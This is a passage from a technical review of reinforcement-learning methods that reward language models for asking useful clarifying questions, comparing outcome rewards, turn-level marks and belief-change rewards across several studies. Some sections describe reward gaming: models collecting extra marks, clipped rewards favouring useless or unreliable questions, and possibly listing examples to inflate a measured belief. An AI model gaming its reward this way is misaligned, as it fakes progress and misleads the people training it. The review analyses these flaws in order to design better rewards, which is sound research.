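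But MediQ gives a question a plus for drawing out a new fact even if the fact isn't useful. A question that gets a patient with chest pain to say what she had for breakfast earns the same plus as one that reveals the pain eases when she leans forward. If her record doesn't mention the effect of leaning forward, she can't answer, and the better question gets a minus. The marks on belief updates have a similar weakness, because after an informative reply the MediQ rule checks how much the model's confidences changed but not whether they moved towards the right answer.

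A second rating of the questions suggests that this matters. By Zou and colleagues' own measure, adding marks for both questions and belief updates to the outcome reward raised the quality of MediQ questions from 0.22 to 0.54. When GPT-5 rated them with a rubric, the score for questions rose only from 0.28 to 0.34, while the score for belief updates rose from 0.36 to 0.67. Much of the improvement in diagnosis may therefore come from using replies better. In the film task, where the rule identifies informative comparisons more directly, GPT-5's rating of the questions also rose sharply, from 0.18 to 0.67.

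### How accurate the marks have to be

The marks don't have to be perfect. Zou and colleagues show that, to a first approximation, the extra improvement in how informative the questions are is proportional to

$$2 \times \text{accuracy} - 1.$$

Marks that are right 80% of the time give 60% of the benefit of perfect marks. Marks that are right half the time give no benefit, and those that are right less than half the time do harm.

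Accuracy here is a weighted average that gives more weight to turns that make more difference to what the model could learn. Suppose a judge correctly marks nine minor questions, each with a weight of 1, but wrongly marks one crucial question, which has a weight of 20. The judge is right nine times out of ten, but the weighted accuracy is only 9/29, or 31%, so the marks do harm. A judge who scores A and B as useless in the cable example makes this kind of mistake.

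To test the effect of errors, the researchers flipped some of the marks at random.

| Share of marks flipped | Films, three features | Troubleshooting, hard |
|---|---|---|
| No marks used | 18.3 | 21.3 |
| 0% | 80.3 | 36.0 |
| 10% | 40.0 | 30.3 |
| 20% | 65.0 | 29.0 |
| 30% | 31.3 | 27.6 |
| 40% | 22.3 | 30.6 |
| 50% | 30.3 | 23.3 |

Marks with errors still led to higher scores than no marks, but the results are erratic. In the film task, flipping 20% of the marks lowered the score less than flipping 10%. Flipping half of them makes the marks pure noise, which should not help, yet the score was 12 points higher than with no marks. Differences of that size on this task may therefore be due to chance.

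Systematic errors, such as always approving of routine questions, don't cancel out as random ones can. Zou and colleagues tested something closer to this case by changing only minus marks to plus. The film score fell to 30.67 when they changed 30% of them and to 26.00 when they changed half, so overly generous marks removed most of the benefit.

Adding the same marks to the reward worked less well than using them to shift credit. In the film task, the difference was small with accurate marks (73.67 against 80.33) but much larger when 20% of marks were flipped at random (32.33 against 65.00). When marks add to the reward, a model that collects four plus marks gets twice as much reward from them as one that collects two, so it can raise its reward by collecting more marks. When marks only shift credit, the plus marks in an episode share a fixed total, however many there are. Shifting credit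 also makes the critic's task easier, since it has to predict only the final result and not the marks.

### When the final score was enough

Pranav M R and colleagues got much better questions by rewarding only the final result. They started with detailed descriptions of photographs, hid between 1 and 15 details from each, and had a language model turn the rest into a short request for a picture. The assistant, Qwen3-8B, questioned a simulated user who knew the full description, then wrote its own description. Its reward was the share of hidden details that its description recovered, so recovering six out of eight gave a reward of 0.75.

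The model had 32 conversations for each request. Training subtracted their average reward from each conversation's reward and applied the difference to everything the assistant wrote in that conversation. A wasted question therefore got the same credit as a useful one in the same conversation, as with GRPO.

Training raised the share of hidden details that the assistant recovered on new requests from 27.7% to 78.2% when it could ask one question per hidden detail. When it couldn't ask anything, the share barely changed, going from 14.8% to 13.6%. The improvement therefore came from the conversation and not from better guessing, unlike much of the improvement in MediQ.

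The assistant learned less about when to stop asking questions. The number of questions was fixed during training, so it never had to decide. When Pranav M R and colleagues later let it choose, it usually stopped too soon and recovered 7 to 13 points less.

They also tested the assistant with people in a preregistered study, meaning they published their plan beforehand. The results cover 76 participants and 456 sessions. In each session, a participant looked at a photograph, wrote a request for a matching picture and answered as many of the assistant's questions as they liked, up to 15. An image generator then drew the picture from the assistant's description. Each participant used both the trained and the untrained assistant.

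Conversations with the trained assistant improved the descriptions and the pictures about twice as much as conversations with the untrained one, measured by similarity to the originals. Participants answered 2.8 questions per session on average instead of 4.9, and finished in 7.3 minutes instead of 8.9. But the questions were about 21 words longer and the answers 17 words longer, and the whole dialogue took 267 words instead of 195. The trained assistant therefore demanded more of participants than the number of questions suggests.

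Participants could look at the photograph throughout, so they always knew what they wanted. Many real users don't know what they want, and some would prefer to leave details to the assistant. The study also compared the trained assistant only with the untrained one, so it doesn't show whether adding a mark for each turn would have improved the assistant further.

### Mixed rewards

Some methods reward both the final result and progress towards it. In *Pause or Fabricate?*, Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2026) removed a necessary sentence from maths problems and gave the model up to four turns. The model can ask for the missing fact just by declaring that the information is insufficient, so the training mostly concerns when to ask. Their method, GRIL, combines a reward for the right answer with a bonus for noticing the gap. The bonus halves with each turn the model waits. Half of the training problems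 were complete, and the model lost reward if it asked for more information on those.

A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters went from detecting 4.6% of the gaps to 90.8%, and from solving 1.8% of the incomplete problems to 61.6%. Supervised fine-tuning on the same kind of data reached 64.6% and 31.6%. When the model called a problem incomplete, it was right 96% of the time. It also got better at using the missing sentence. Even when it received that sentence without having noticed the gap, its success rate rose from 36.9% to 48.2%.

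*UserRL* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of giving credit in longer conversations, such as planning a trip or guessing what a user has in mind. Each turn earned a reward if it made measurable progress. Training directly on these rewards soon collapsed because most turns earned nothing. In the guessing game, for example, a clarifying question earned zero even if it ruled out many possibilities.

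The table shows the average scores of an 8-billion-parameter model on eight tasks. A discounted total gives more weight to progress made early in the conversation.

| Credit for each turn | Score for the whole conversation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The same for every turn | Discounted total | 0.565 |
| Based on the rewards that follow it | Discounted total | 0.554 |
| Based on its own reward, with a minimum of 0.5 | Discounted total | 0.534 |
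| The same for every turn | Plain total | 0.508 |

Giving every turn equal credit worked best, and the choice between a discounted and a plain total mattered more than how credit was divided among the turns. This is stronger evidence against crude turn-level rewards than against turn-level critique in general. As Qian and colleagues point out, their formulas couldn't distinguish an insightful question from an irrelevant one if both earned nothing at the time. A judge who could distinguish them might have done better.

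Pranav M R and colleagues also tried two of the games with real people, though only five took part. These people gave more helpful hints than the simulated user, and in one game the same model's score rose from 0.56 to 0.78.

### Why outcome reward works on some tasks

Conversation length alone doesn't explain the different results. Outcome reward didn't improve the questions in tasks limited to 8 to 12 turns, but it worked in the picture task, which allowed up to 15 questions.

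| Study | Limit on length | Final reward |
|---|---|---|
| Andukuri and colleagues | 3 turns | Probability of an ideal answer |
| Qiu and colleagues | 4 turns | Right or wrong, plus a bonus for noticing the gap |
| Zou and colleagues, MediQ | 8 turns | Right or wrong |
| Pranav M R and colleagues | 15 questions in training | Share of hidden details recovered |
| Qian and colleagues | 16 turns | Total progress |

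Partial credit probably helps a lot. Suppose ten details are missing and the model asks ten questions, nine of which each recover a detail half the time. A useful tenth question raises the reward by 0.1, regardless of how the others turn out. Telling it from a wasted question with 95% probability takes about 12 attempts with each, so a group of 32 conversations can be enough. If the reward required all ten details, the useful question would change the result only when the other nine had all succeeded, which happens on average once in 512 attempts.

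But partial credit isn't always enough. In another version of the film task, the final reward depended on how close the model came to the user's tastes. This reward alone raised Qwen's score from 2.67 to 30.52, but adding marks on questions raised it to 39.62, and adding marks on both questions and belief updates raised it to 47.89. A reply in this task depends on several tastes at once, so the model has to work out what it implies about each. In the picture task, by contrast, the user might say that the car is red, and the model only has to include this in its description. It can recover each detail separately, and it rarely wastes a good question by mishandling the reply.

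The picture task also offers fewer shortcuts, because the assistant can't guess most of the missing details. In MediQ, a model can earn far more reward just by getting better at choosing an answer from the case description.

Finally, the experiments differed in how much practice they gave the model. When Zou and colleagues used GRPO instead of PPO, they sampled only three conversations per request. If the model succeeds half the time, all three conversations have the same result in a quarter of cases, and the model learns nothing from comparing them. Researchers could separate these explanations by training on the picture task with an all-or-nothing reward, and by varying the number of conversations per request with and without marks for each turn.

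## Rewarding a question by how much its answer changes the model's beliefs

Plus and minus marks show whether a reply helped, but not how much. Several methods published since 2025 use the size of the change as the reward. After each reply, they measure how probable the correct solution has become and reward the question for the rise. If $b_t$ is the probability of the correct solution after turn $t$, the basic reward is

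$$r_t = \log b_t - \log b_{t-1}.$$

Suppose a patient has pericarditis, and a model that doesn't know this asks three questions. The probabilities below are invented, and the logarithms are natural.

| Reply | Probability of pericarditis | Reward | Reward if falls count as zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 10% | – | – |
| The pain is sharp | 20% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Stairs sometimes bring it on | 15% | −0.29 | 0 |
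| Leaning forward eases it | 60% | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| Total | | 1.79 | 2.08 |

The logarithm gives a rise from 1% to 2% the same reward as a rise from 50% to 100%. This matters in long searches, where a good early question may raise the probability of the right solution only slightly.

If the model's beliefs are accurate, the average reward over all possible solutions and replies equals the information gain about the solution. So if the solution is a jacket's size and all four jackets are medium, asking which jacket the shopper means earns no reward. But the reward doesn't depend on how harmful a mistake would be, so asking about a rare but dangerous allergy earns little.

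### The model's own belief in a secret word

Auzina, Strüber and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction*, read the belief off the model they are training. Their method, ΔBelief-RL, trains small Qwen3 models to play Twenty Questions, in which the model has 20 yes-or-no questions to find a secret word. After each reply, they add the words "Is the secret" to the conversation and record the probability that the model gives to the secret word coming next. Each turn then earns

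$$r_t = r_{\text{end}} + \lambda \max(\log b_t - \log b_{t-1},\, 0) + r_{\text{penalty}}.$$

Here $r_{\text{end}}$ is 2 for every turn of a successful game and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ is 0.1. The penalties are 0.05 for each turn, 1 for a repeated question and 5 for an invalid one. The model plays 16 games with each word, and training compares each turn's reward with the rewards for the same turn in the other games.

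Before training with this reward, Auzina and colleagues checked that it measured something useful. They gave the Qwen models transcripts of another model's games and found that the Qwen models' belief in the secret word rose faster in successful games. They also had the models write eight questions at each turn and kept the one whose reply raised this belief most. This clearly improved success, but choosing questions this way requires already knowing the secret word.

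The table shows success rates on 433 new words.

| Training | 1.7B model | 4B model |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on example games | 10.0% | 13.3% |
| Then outcome reward only | 16.5% | 24.4% |
| Then ΔBelief-RL | 24.8% | 33.7% |

The paper also gives 35.7% for the 4B model with ΔBelief-RL, without explaining the difference. DeepSeek-V3.2, a far larger model that was not trained on the game, succeeded 14.4% of the time. The comparison with outcome reward doesn't isolate the effect of the belief reward, because ΔBelief-RL also compares attempts turn by turn.

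The 4B model also outperformed outcome-only training on other tasks, by 12.6 percentage points when guessing a city, 28.5 when questioning a source about a murder, and 11.1 in simulated customer service. In the original game with 50 questions instead of 20, it led by about 26 points.

In one customer service case, a car vibrated because of a worn engine mount. The outcome-only model's first eleven questions were about the kind of car, and it never found the fault. The ΔBelief model found it in ten questions. But the ΔBelief model still wastes questions. In one game, after the answers had narrowed the secret to an apple, a pear or an orange, it asked four questions in a row about other fruits.

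### A frozen model as the yardstick

Li and colleagues measure belief with a frozen model, so the yardstick doesn't change during training. Their method, CIGAsk, compares the probability of the correct answer $y^*$ with and without the user's reply $u_t$:

$$\mathrm{CIG}_t = \log P_{\text{frozen}}(y^* \mid \text{history with } u_t) - \log P_{\text{frozen}}(y^* \mid \text{history without } u_t).$$

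Both histories contain the question, so if it happens to mention the right answer, that affects both terms and the difference still mostly reflects the reply. CIGAsk limits the result to between −0.5 and 2, so a misleading reply can still make it negative. The result reaches the upper limit when a reply makes the right answer about 7.4 times as probable, and larger increases don't raise it further.

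This reward can't teach a model to ask questions if it never asks any, so CIGAsk also adjusts the reward at the end of the episode. It adds 0.3 if the model asked about an ambiguous request, and subtracts 0.3 if the model asked about a clear request or didn't ask about an ambiguous one. It adds nothing if the model answered a clear request directly.

The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter model on PACIFIC, a set of questions about financial tables. Answer quality runs from 0 to 100.

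| Training | Answer quality | Quality after asking | Asks when ambiguous | Asks when clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 58.1 | – | 0% | 0% |
| Outcome reward only | 68.3 | 65.7 | 8.7% | 3.5% |
| With the belief reward | 73.6 | 73.3 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| With the bonus for when to ask | 74.4 | 70.0 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| With both | 79.5 | 76.8 | 87.3% | 26.0% |
| With both, but no frozen model | 60.7 | 35.9 | 23.3% | 9.8% |

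The bonus mostly taught the model when to ask, and the belief reward seems to have made its questions more useful. The column for quality after asking allows only a rough comparison, because each version asked about a different set of requests. In the last row, the model being trained measured its own beliefs, and the result was worse than with no belief reward.

Each figure comes from a single training run, so chance may explain some of the differences. When Li and colleagues changed the bonus to 0.1 or 0.5, answer quality fell to about 70, lower than with no bonus. It would be surprising if a small bonus were really worse than both no bonus and a larger one.

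The model also asks too often, given that only about 16% of the requests in the dataset are ambiguous. At the rates in the table, about 61% of the requests it asks about are clear. When the same training started from Gemma 2 9B, the resulting model asked a question for 81.3% of ambiguous requests and only 3.1% of clear ones.

The reward also depends on the simulated user. Answer quality fell to 67.7 with a 3-billion-parameter simulator but stayed at 78.3 with a 7-billion-parameter one. Li and colleagues checked eight of the smaller simulator's replies by hand, and only one matched what the user meant. The larger simulator got all eight right.

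### Counting the candidates that remain

In the number-guessing game that Nath and colleagues built, no model has to estimate a belief, because the remaining candidates are equally likely and a program can count them. Their method, ECHO, rewards each question mainly for the share of candidates that the reply rules out, then compares that reward with the rewards for the same turn in other attempts. Only this comparison distinguishes ECHO from the ordinary GRPO in their experiment, which used the same rewards but summed them over the episode.

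Nath and colleagues also prove that a total for the episode blurs the credit for single turns. Let $G$ be the total, and $A_t$ the advantage that the action at turn $t$ really deserves, including its effect on later turns. For any rule $\phi$ that sets the credit from the total alone, the smallest possible average squared error is

$$\min_\phi \mathbb{E}\big[(\phi(G) - A_t)^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(A_t \mid G)\big].$$

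This is above zero whenever turns that deserve different credit can occur in episodes with the same total. For example, suppose two attempts both succeed in choosing between a cable and an adapter, but one opens with a useful question and the other opens by asking about the colour of the user's desk. If the openings deserve credits of 0.2 and −0.2, a rule based on the total must give both the same credit. The best single value is 0, which gives an average squared error of 0.04.

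Errors from outcome reward slow learning but average out over many attempts, so the theorem doesn't show that outcome reward teaches the wrong questions. The theorem is also an incomplete argument for ECHO, because $A_t$ includes the benefit of later turns, which ECHO's reward for a turn leaves out.

Still, ECHO had a large practical effect in the experiment. A model with only 1.5 billion parameters found the number within ten turns in 45.3% of games after training with ECHO, and in 14.7% after training with GRPO. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 43.1% of games without training on the game. Questions that ruled out no candidates made up 18.6% of turns with ECHO and 39.2% with GRPO.

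However, the prompt lists the remaining candidates at every turn, so the model doesn't have to work out what earlier replies imply. In most conversations, nobody has such a list. Nath and colleagues also tested ECHO in a building game where one player follows incomplete instructions from three others. There they mainly rewarded progress on the structure, not the number of candidates ruled out. A 7-billion-parameter model completed more structures than Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 5.

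### Changes in action, and facts that matter together

Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to search agents in *Information Gain-based Policy Optimization*, before these three methods appeared. The reward for each search is the increase in the probability that the trained model assigns to the correct answer, and the last turn receives the outcome reward.

*InfoPO* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) rewards questions without needing the correct answer. It measures how much less probable the model's next message would have been if the reply had been "No information found." A question therefore earns a reward if its reply changed what the model did next, whether or not the change was an improvement. To keep training aimed at completing the task, InfoPO adds the outcome reward and gives the information reward less weight when attempts at the same task have clearly different outcomes.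 The information reward helps most when all attempts fail or all succeed, because the outcome reward then provides no training signal. On one benchmark of long customer-service tasks, about three quarters of the groups of attempts early in training either all failed or all succeeded.

*ProMed* (Ding, Huang and colleagues, 2025) addresses the problem that a medical fact may be useful only in combination with others. The method starts from a list of facts about the patient and calculates each fact's Shapley value, a measure from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. Here, the Shapley value is how much a fact raises the log-probability of the correct diagnosis when the facts are revealed one at a time, averaged over all possible orders. The method rewards a question for each new fact it brings out, weighted by that fact's Shapley value.

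On an English set of medical exam questions, an 8-billion-parameter model trained with ProMed answered 55.6% correctly. Without the Shapley weights, it answered 54.6% correctly, a difference well within the margin of error. On Chinese exam questions, which were not part of its training, the difference was larger, with 45.5% correct using the weights and 42.7% without them.

### Whether the first necessary question earns anything

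In the cable example, the assistant must ask about both the laptop's socket (A) and the monitor's (B), while asking for the user's guess (C) gives only a 60% chance of success. The solution here is the correct recommendation. Its probability is still 50% after A, so A gets a reward of 0. B then raises it to 100% and gets 0.69. C gets 0.18 if the user guesses right and −0.22 if not, which averages 0.02. With the belief reward alone, C therefore scores slightly higher than A on average. A judge who looks one step ahead also prefers C to A.

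For A to get proper credit, either B's reward or the final result has to reach it. The table shows what the formulas do.

| Method | Belief reward for A | Does B's belief reward reach A? | Does the final result reach A? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ΔBelief-RL | 0 | No | Yes |
| CIGAsk | about 0 | No | Yes |
| ECHO | 0.5 or 0, depending on the list of candidates | No | No |
| InfoPO | 0 if the next message stays the same | No | Yes |
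| ProMed | above 0 | No, but the weights account for B | Yes, in proportion to A's belief reward |

With ΔBelief-RL, nearly all the reward for the opening question comes from the final result. Suppose the model follows A with B a share $p$ of the time and otherwise wastes its second question. With the weights from Twenty Questions and without penalties, the turn with A earns $1 + p$ on average. The turn with C earns 1.2 from the final result and about 0.01 from the belief reward. A is therefore the better opening only if $p$ is above 0.21, compared with 0.20 without the belief reward. The belief reward can still help indirectly by immediately reinforcing B whenever the model asks it after A. As $p$ rises, the final result increasingly favours A.

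CIGAsk gives the final result to every turn too, but it can also lower A's advantage. It compares each question's belief reward with the others from all attempts at the same request. The formula leaves out rewards of exactly zero, but a language model's probabilities almost never stay exactly the same. If the reply to A changes the log-probability by just 0.001, comparing this with B's 0.69 lowers A's advantage. The credit from the final result then has to offset this reduction.

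With ECHO, as with information gain, the result depends on which hidden fact the candidates describe. If the candidates are the four possible combinations of sockets, the answer to A rules out half of them, while the answer to C rules out none because the user might be wrong. If the candidates are just "cable" and "adapter", the answer to A rules out neither, so A earns 0.

InfoPO gives A no reward if the model would ask "Does the monitor have the new socket?" regardless of what the user said about the laptop. If the model instead writes "Since your laptop has the new socket, does the monitor have it too?", the user's reply about the laptop makes this message more probable, and A gets some reward. So the reward depends partly on how the model phrases its next question.

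ProMed is the only one of these methods designed to deal with this problem. Suppose its list has three facts: the two sockets and a correct guess by the user. Their Shapley values are 0.29 for each socket and 0.12 for the guess, so A and B rank well above C. But ProMed then converts these values into weights using a formula that keeps every weight positive and brings small values closer together. The weights are 0.35, 0.35 and 0.30, so C's reward is 85% of A's.

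A simpler remedy would be to add the belief rewards from later turns to each question's credit, so that A gets some credit for B's 0.69. None of ΔBelief-RL, CIGAsk and ECHO does this.

### When an extra reward leaves the goal unchanged

Adding rewards for progress is an old technique called reward shaping. It can speed up learning, but it can also change which behaviour earns the most. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out when it is safe. Choose any function $\Phi$ that gives each situation a number, called its potential. For a step from situation $s$ to $s'$, add the reward

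$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards. The best policy stays the same. Without further knowledge of the task, no other kind of added reward gives this guarantee, apart from rescaling the original reward.

With no discount, the intermediate potentials cancel when the added rewards are summed, so the total depends only on the first and last potentials. A learner therefore gains no extra reward from a detour. The unclipped change in log-belief has this form, with $\Phi = \log b$. In the example of the patient with pericarditis, any sequence of questions that raises the belief from 10% to 60% earns a total of log(60/10) = 1.79.

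The guarantee also requires every ending to have the same potential, usually zero. An ordinary belief reward doesn't meet this condition, so the total includes a bonus for ending with a high belief in the right answer. If the model is already 90% sure of the right answer, another question that raises this to 99% earns about 0.1, even though the model's answer stays the same. If the penalty for asking is small enough, this can encourage unnecessary questions.

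The theorem also assumes that the learner maximizes the total reward. ΔBelief-RL, CIGAsk and ECHO give each question only its own belief reward, so the guarantee wouldn't cover them even without clipping.

Clipping also rewards a belief twice if it rises from 40% to 60%, falls back and rises again, because the fall isn't penalised. Ng and colleagues trace some well-known failures to rewards that, like this one, don't have the potential form. In one, a simulated cyclist earned a reward for moving towards a goal but received no penalty for moving away, and it learned to ride in circles. In the cable example, clipping raises C's average reward from 0.02 to 0.11, because the reward includes the user's correct guesses but not the wrong ones. Clipping therefore favours unreliable replies that move the belief a lot in both directions.

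In ΔBelief-RL, the penalties limit this. At $\lambda = 0.1$, a reply has to make the secret word about 1.65 times as probable to offset the 0.05 penalty for the turn. Clipping also worked best in practice. When Auzina and colleagues removed it, large negative rewards made training less stable. The theorem establishes which policy is best once learning is complete, but not how reliably a small model will learn that policy.

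ECHO's share of eliminated candidates doesn't telescope either. With eight candidates, halving the list three times earns 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.5. Ruling them out one at a time takes seven questions and earns about 1.72. ECHO avoids this problem by never adding up the shares, but the GRPO model in the same experiment learned from totals. This may have put GRPO at a disadvantage, although bonuses for finishing quickly would have reduced that disadvantage. A reward based on the change in the logarithm of the number of candidates would telescope.

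Comparing attempts turn by turn causes another distortion. Suppose the model starts two attempts with a 1% belief in the right answer. In the first attempt, its belief rises to 80% after one question and 100% after two. In the second, it rises to 2% and then 80%. The gains at the second turn are 0.22 and 3.69, so the attempt that did better overall gets less credit for that turn because it had little left to gain. Nath and colleagues acknowledge that the model's beliefs may differ between attempts by the same turn. Dividing by the number of remaining candidates helps, but it doesn't make the situations equal.

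Rescaling each turn's rewards to the same spread also hides how much a question helped, as in the cable example. Even so, when Nath and colleagues compared whole episodes instead of individual turns in ECHO's game, the success rate fell by roughly a third.

### Luck, poor calibration and ways to cheat

A belief reward depends on the user's reply. With four equally likely jackets, "Is it the one by the window?" earns 1.39 if the answer is yes and 0.29 if it is no. Its average is 0.56, while "Which one do you mean?" always earns 1.39, so the model should learn to prefer the open question. But in ΔBelief-RL, all 16 games in a group have the same secret word. A lucky guess can therefore score higher than 15 better opening questions, and only games with other words can correct this.

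Probabilities from a language model may also be poorly calibrated, meaning that they don't match how often the model is right. Suppose a model treats users' guesses as 60% reliable when they are no better than chance. The unclipped reward for asking for a guess is then slightly negative on average (−0.02), as it should be, but the clipped reward is 0.09, so the model would learn to ask a useless question.

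The wording of a question can also change the measured belief. Language models tend to give a word a higher probability once it or a related word has appeared in the conversation, so a model could raise its reward by naming many examples in each question. In the published games about guessing a city, the ΔBelief model often lists places or features, as in "such as Varanasi, Delhi, or Kolkata", while the outcome-only model usually names one place at a time. Listing examples can also be a good strategy, so this difference doesn't prove that the model is exploiting the reward. Auzina and colleagues could test for this by measuring the belief after the question but before the reply, or by using CIGAsk's comparison with and without the reply.

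Training with ΔBelief-RL made the 4B model's belief in the secret word rise faster during games, as intended. It made no visible difference to the 1.7B model's belief, although that model's success rate more than doubled. Some of the 1.7B model's improvement may therefore have come from something other than more informative questions, such as fewer repeated questions or better final guesses.

A large information reward also doesn't guarantee a correct answer. *CIGPO* (2026) added up the rewards in each episode for agents that read evidence over several turns. The total averaged 4.06 for correct answers, 2.10 for wrong answers and 2.97 for answers in an invalid format. The paper notes that easy questions may explain part of the gap between right and wrong answers.

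Belief rewards can also outweigh the reward for success. In Twenty Questions, the change in log-belief at a single turn ranged from about −22 to 24. At $\lambda = 0.1$, the largest rise earns 2.4, more than the 2 points for winning. At $\lambda = 0.5$, it earns 12, and Auzina and colleagues found that training collapsed at this value and above.

Kong and colleagues checked whether their information reward led to vague questions that invite long replies. Of the tenth of turns with the highest information reward, 58.8% were questions about specific missing details and 12.4% were general open questions. But when they kept the weight of the information reward fixed regardless of outcomes, general questions became much more common and conversations grew longer.

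All these methods except InfoPO need the correct solution during training. Games, exams and questions about tables have one, but many different speeches could satisfy a request for a birthday speech. Auzina and colleagues note that rewarding belief in a single reference answer might make a model's answers less varied. InfoPO's information reward doesn't need a correct solution, but it wasn't enough by itself. When Kong and colleagues removed the outcome reward, a 7-billion-parameter model's average score across their benchmarks fell from 0.455 to 0.312, not far above the 0.267 it scored before training.
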